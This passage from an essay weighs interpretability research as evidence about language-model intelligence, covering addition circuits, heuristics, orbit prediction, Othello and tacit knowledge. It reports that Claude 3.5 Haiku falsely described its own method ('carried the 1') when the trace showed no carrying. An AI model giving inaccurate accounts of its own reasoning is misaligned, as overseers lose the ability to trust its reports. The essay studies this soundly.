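Several of the critics' empirical claims were reasonable in early 2026 but are now out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that AI had solved only isolated problems in mathematics, some of which were open mainly because few people had worked on them, and that it did so by quickly recombining known techniques. That does not describe AI's proofs of the local smoothing conjecture and VP ≠ VNP, problems that many experts had worked on for decades. They also make it hard to maintain that the models struggle with long chains of reasoning.

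The critics also cited research from 2023 that concluded AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job. AI's score on the Remote Labor Index has since risen from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. The critics also cited an economist's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. It is too early to check this estimate, and even if accurate, it would be weak evidence about intelligence, since firms can be slow to make use of able people too.

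Their complaint that models are unreliable outside familiar tests has held up better. Claude Fable 5.2 fell short of a professional on most of the freelance projects, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost 30 points lower on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up. A person of ordinary intelligence can also fail at specialist work or do badly with unfamiliar equipment, but few people who could prove a famous conjecture would be so uneven. This unevenness is a reason to doubt that the models' abilities fit together the way a person's do.

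## What researchers found inside language models

One way to find out whether a language model's abilities fit together is to look inside it. Anyone with a copy of a model can read every number in it, but there are billions of them and none are labelled. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the numbers do. Their findings can be evidence of how a model will behave. If psychologism is right, they can also be a reason to change the judgement of whether a model is intelligent, even when its behaviour has stayed the same.

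### Reading and altering a network

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and passes the list through layers that contain thousands of simple units called neurons. A neuron's activation measures how well the current input matches a pattern learned in training. An active neuron adds its own fixed list of numbers to the list passing through the layers, which makes some continuations of the text more likely and others less.

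To read this activity, researchers often use a probe, a small separate program trained to predict some fact from the activations alone. If a probe can predict the answer to a sum before the model prints it, the activations contain that information, but the model might not use it. To test this, researchers also alter the activity by switching neurons off or copying activations from one run of the model into another. If the output changes as they expected, the part they altered probably helps to produce it.

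Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues trained a more readable replacement for the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The replacement has 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The researchers traced which features influence which others, using the method Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing*, and then checked their findings by altering the original model.

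For example, the model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This swap would not have changed the answer if the model had only memorised it, though the trace also showed a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

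The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. They published the successes, and even those capture only a small part of what the model does.

### How one model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how the same model adds 36 and 59, and found two processes running in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other finds the exact last digit. It detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and a feature that works like an entry in a small addition table gives a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model answers 95.

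The table compares this with two more familiar methods.

| | Complete lookup table | School method | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | 10,000 stored answers, for every pair from 0 to 99 | Sums of single digits and a rule for carrying | Sums of last digits and rough sums of whole numbers |
| How it gets 95 | Finds the entry for 36 and 59 | 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | Near 92 and ends in 5 |
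| A likely mistake | A missing or wrong entry | A forgotten carry | A rough sum that is too far out |

If this is a fair summary of the model's method, it suggests which mistakes to look for. If the model's rough sum for 36 + 59 were 89, it would answer 85, the nearest number ending in 5. A pupil who forgot to carry would also write 85. But 31 + 52 = 83 involves no carrying, so the pupil could not make that mistake there, while the model would answer 93 if its rough sum were again 89. An examiner could therefore tell the two methods apart by setting enough sums.

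When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The trace for that conversation showed the same two processes as before, and no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to calculate in a different way from how it learned to give explanations. Its explanations imitate those in its training data, and people who explain sums usually describe the school method.

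The model's explanation was a claim about its own inner workings, so examining those workings settled whether the explanation was true, which the answer and the explanation alone had left open. It is much less clear that the discovery should change anyone's mind about whether the model can add. A person who estimated that the sum was about 92, and knew that it ended in 5, would get credit for answering 95. The finding does weaken one kind of behavioural evidence. A judge who asks a machine to explain its reasoning, as Turing's examiner did, learns whether it can give a good explanation, but may not learn how it reached the answer.

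The model also used the table of last digits for tasks other than sums. The feature for 6 and 9 was active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model gave the year as 1998. Changing one reply in Block's lookup machine, by contrast, would leave all the others unchanged.

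### Many small heuristics

Other models seem to do arithmetic less neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, and found what they call a "bag of heuristics". For example, when the model calculates 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to different properties of the numbers. Each neuron makes some answers slightly more likely, and the correct answer gets the most support in total.

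A simplified example shows how weak clues can together identify one number. Of the 31 whole numbers from 150 to 180, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and of these only 158 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The real heuristics overlap, and they add support for some answers instead of ruling others out.

For each of the four basic arithmetic operations, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or about 1.5% of the neurons in a layer, were enough for nearly all of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a recognisable type of heuristic. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that the heuristic applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. They concluded that the model uses something between a general algorithm and a memory of particular answers.

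The researchers predicted the effects of this damage much better than they predicted the model's ordinary mistakes. When they compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones, they found that the sums the model got wrong had more heuristic neurons on average. They had expected fewer, because they suspected that the model made mistakes on sums that too few heuristics covered. The only difference in the expected direction was that the neurons supported the correct answer slightly less on the sums the model got wrong.

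Llama3-8B receives every number up to 1,000 as a single unit, so it does not get the separate digits that the school method works on. The findings therefore do not establish that the model was incapable of discovering that method. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models which process one digit at a time might work differently, and that the types of heuristic they identified are easy for people to recognise.

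Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether a model's bag of heuristics for arithmetic depends on how a problem is presented. They gave three small Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and computer code. The models sometimes solved a problem in one form and failed in another, but they used a core group of the same neurons for all three forms. Copying this group's activations from a successful run into a failed run with the same numbers corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

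Naganna and colleagues infer that the models have a single mechanism for arithmetic and sometimes fail to activate it properly. The shared neurons are good evidence for a single mechanism. The repairs are weaker evidence that the failures come from poor activation, because the copied activations may have carried over the answer the successful run had already reached. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that every failure on a reworded problem means the model had only memorised the original wording.

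### Predicting which sums go wrong

People who add on paper start at the right, so they know each carry before they need it. A language model usually writes its answer from the left, so it has to anticipate carries from columns it has not reached. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined how a small model, Qwen3-4B, does this, using 10,000 problems that each added three ten-digit numbers.

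They define a column's carry potential as the total of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the total of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. The whole-number part is the correct carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and adding the carry gives 6, the first digit of 651.

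Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry potential with a small random error and then, in effect, rounds it down. An error of a few hundredths doesn't change the carry if the true value is 1.51. But in 131 + 142 + 126, the tens and ones columns both add up to 9, so the carry potential is 0.99. The correct answer is 399, but an estimate of 1.01 would produce a carry of 1 and a first digit of 4. Mistakes should therefore be most common when the carry potential is close to a whole number, and the model's mistakes followed this pattern. Probes could often read the correct digit from the activations when the model was about to write the wrong one, and the researchers used this to correct some of its answers.

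This study uses mechanism as evidence more successfully than the other studies of arithmetic, because it predicts which sums the model is likely to get wrong. A sceptic could check that prediction without examining the model's internals.

Researchers have found similar weaknesses in very small networks. According to *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024), Quirke and Barez worked out how a one-layer network added five-digit numbers and found that it failed on sums such as 77778 + 22222. In that sum, the last digits produce a carry that has to pass through every other column, because each of those columns adds up to 9.

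*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) reports on networks that had learned all the two-digit sums but failed on three-digit ones. The two-digit sums include every pair of digits with and without a carry, and these 200 cases (10 × 10 × 2) are all that the addition method taught in school requires. In the answer to a two-digit sum, the hundreds place can only be empty or contain a carried 1, and the networks at first treated it only as a signal for a carry. Someone who had seen only their two-digit answers could easily have believed that they knew how to add.

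### Orbits and game boards

Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits long before Newton explained those shapes by gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravity. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems, much as developers train a language model on text. When it predicted planets' positions in new systems, it scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

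By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict forces, then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five sets of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them sensible. One involved the cosine of a cosine of a mass and left out distance. When they ran the same search on the predictions of a comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they found the correct law every time.

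Vafa and colleagues gave the network a new task and examined its answers. They deliberately did not look inside it, though people could easily mistake the result for a discovery about the network's insides. It failed at a task that anyone able to apply Newton's law would have managed, so a supporter of the behavioural view can readily accept the result.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside the network and traced part of the failure to the way it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins without indicating which bins were next to each other. The network had only partly learned this, and without an accurate map it could not calculate distances. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, and added small errors to the training data so that the networks would learn to recover from their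 own mistakes.

What these networks learned depended on how much of the past they could use. When a network had up to 100 earlier positions, probes could recover the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with a score of 0.998, but the force only to about 0.9. When it had just the last two positions, probes recovered the force with a score of 0.999 and the ellipse less well. This makes sense, because two positions are not enough to fit an ellipse but do give the planet's velocity. For a short time step t, the next position is roughly

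2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × t²,

and gravity determines the acceleration.

Liu and colleagues think that only the second type of network has the kind of model that scientific understanding requires, even though the first type predicted orbits more accurately. They seem to be judging the networks by mechanism, but mainly because they think a network that has found the force law should cope better with situations unlike any in its training. This is a prediction about behaviour, and they present it as speculation. Limiting a network to two positions also gives it a large hint about physics, so some of the insight came from the researchers, as the Dreyfus brothers said of earlier networks.

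Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the game Othello without showing it a board. They could read the positions of the pieces from its activations, and altering these activations changed which moves it predicted. Vafa and colleagues tested several such networks, whose top predicted move was legal about 90% of the time. When they trained one to draw the board, it often drew the wrong position, but that position frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the correct one. The network had apparently tracked as much of the board as it needed to choose legal moves. This is compatible with Li's finding, since a network can encode much of a board without using all of it for every task.

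### The redescription fallacy

It is a mistake to conclude that a system lacks some mental ability just because its workings can be described in lower-level terms, according to Millière and Buckner, who call this the redescription fallacy in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. Critics often argue this way when they say that a language model cannot reason or understand because it only predicts the next word or only multiplies lists of numbers. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers hitting strings. For the argument to work, a critic would also have to show that a system of that kind could not reason or understand.

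Claude 3.5 Haiku produces one word at a time, but it sometimes plans ahead when writing poetry. Lindsey and colleagues gave it a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it continued with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated features for a word they chose, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found signs of planning in only about half of the poems they examined.

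In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) use a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr that helps explain the mistake. Marr separated the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. Engineers know the physical parts of a language model very well, and they choose the problem they train it on, but they cannot work out the procedure from either. A model that has to predict what follows "36+59=" could use a lookup table, the school method or the mixture that Lindsey and colleagues found.

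The slogan that language models are "just autocomplete" is partly true. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, agrees that the models are first trained to predict text, but points out that people who use the slogan confuse this stage with the finished product, which has had further training and often has access to tools such as databases. Lin also warns against the opposite mistake of treating a fluent style as a sign of beliefs or desires.

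### Arguments from failures and from origins

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses two arguments against crediting language models with minds that avoid the redescription fallacy. One is based on failures like those that expose a pupil who has memorised the answers to a test. If a model really has an ability, it should succeed at every task for which that ability is enough, so each failure makes it less likely that the ability explains the successes.

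This argument is reasonable and uses only behaviour, but a failure may have another cause. Language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few chunks of text, not as separate letters, so the trouble is more like poor eyesight than poor counting. People have blind spots too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer without noticing that the ark was Noah's.

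Keller and Eisenmann describe a more instructive dispute, over whether GPT-3.5, an older model from OpenAI, understood beliefs. Psychologists test whether children understand false beliefs with stories such as one about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A person who has not looked inside will believe that the bag contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 could handle this story, but when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, it still attributed the false belief to someone who could see the popcorn. Ullman took such errors as a sign that the model did not understand beliefs. Other researchers later found that many of the errors disappeared when the story spelled out what the change implied, for instance that people can see what is in a transparent bag. The model seems to have made those errors because it lacked everyday knowledge about such objects.

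A determined defender could find an excuse like these for every failure, so an excuse is only worth accepting if it leads to a separate prediction. For example, if models have trouble with "strawberry" because they process text in chunks, they should do better when someone types the letters with spaces between them.

The other argument is that a model trained on human writing will talk as people do, whatever is going on inside it, so its talk may be poor evidence of a mind. This argument applies very well to the model's claim that it "carried the 1", because the training data explain why it would say this and the trace shows that the claim was false. The same doubt applies when a model says that it wants or enjoys something. But the argument does not apply to the answer 95, because imitating people who add correctly does not explain how the model gets new sums right.

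Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that neither argument rules out minds in language models altogether. They think people can provisionally credit models with knowledge, beliefs and desires, but should be much more careful about consciousness. That seems right about knowledge, because the claim that a model knows something leads to testable predictions. It is less convincing about desires, where people are more likely to rely on the model's descriptions of itself.

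### Rules that nobody wrote

Dreyfus distinguished a rule that only describes what a thing does, as an equation describes the path of Mars, from a rule that the thing follows. The procedures that researchers have found in networks are hard to classify as either.

One of the clearest examples is a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers start again from 0 after reaching a limit, like the hours on a clock. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) explains that Neel Nanda and colleagues found the network converting these sums into rotations around a circle. Suppose the limit is 10, so that 5 + 7 gives 2. Each step is a tenth of a full turn, or 36 degrees. Five steps make 180 degrees and seven make 252, for a total of 432. Subtracting a full turn of 360 leaves 72 degrees, which is two steps. The network learned this procedure without a programmer writing it, and the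 procedure is as exact as anything in Newell and Simon's programs.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, suggests that networks can have what the philosopher Martin Davies called tacit knowledge. A system knows a rule explicitly if, like Cyc, it stores the rule as a statement and retrieves it when needed. It merely conforms to a rule if its outputs happen to match it. Tacit knowledge lies between the two. The system does not store the rule as a statement, but the same internal structure causes its outputs to follow the rule across the cases the rule covers.

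Davies himself did not think that neural networks could meet this standard. Budding argues that language models can, and cites researchers who edited a fact inside a model. After they changed the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Berlin, the model gave Berlin as the location and also mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on a walk to the tower. One change affected many answers, which suggests that those answers depend on a common structure. Budding describes the evidence as preliminary, and some philosophers would object to calling a state "knowledge" if the system cannot put it into words.

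By this standard, the network that rotates numbers around a circle has tacit knowledge of modular addition. Claude 3.5 Haiku has tacit knowledge of how last digits add up, since it uses the same features to add them in sums, journal references and tables of measurements. Llama3-8B is harder to credit with tacit knowledge of a rule for subtraction, because it subtracts using many unrelated heuristics, some of which do not respond when they should. The orbit network that Vafa and colleagues trained conformed to Newton's law without having tacit knowledge of it.

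Having tacit knowledge of a rule is still different from following it as a person does. Someone who follows a rule can usually state it, check an answer against it and notice a mistake. Claude 3.5 Haiku stated a rule it had not used, much as one of the Dreyfus brothers' experts might still recite a beginner's rules. The same model can also write out the school method line by line, using each line to produce the next, which is much closer to how a novice follows rules.

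These findings are some evidence against Dreyfus, who saw no reason to expect exact procedures behind skills that nobody had put into rules. But most of them come from arithmetic, which has explicit rules and where he always expected computers to do well. Even in arithmetic, Llama3-8B relies on many overlapping heuristics that an expert would never have dictated to a programmer.

Dreyfus was more interested in how a system could tell which rule a situation calls for. Lindsey and colleagues traced a small example of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model calculates (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9. Other features respond to the multiplication still to come and lead it to use the 9 as a step towards 27. Here too the model avoids the regress of rules. But Lindsey and colleagues could not explain how it recognises that a journal reference or a table of astronomical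 measurements calls for addition.
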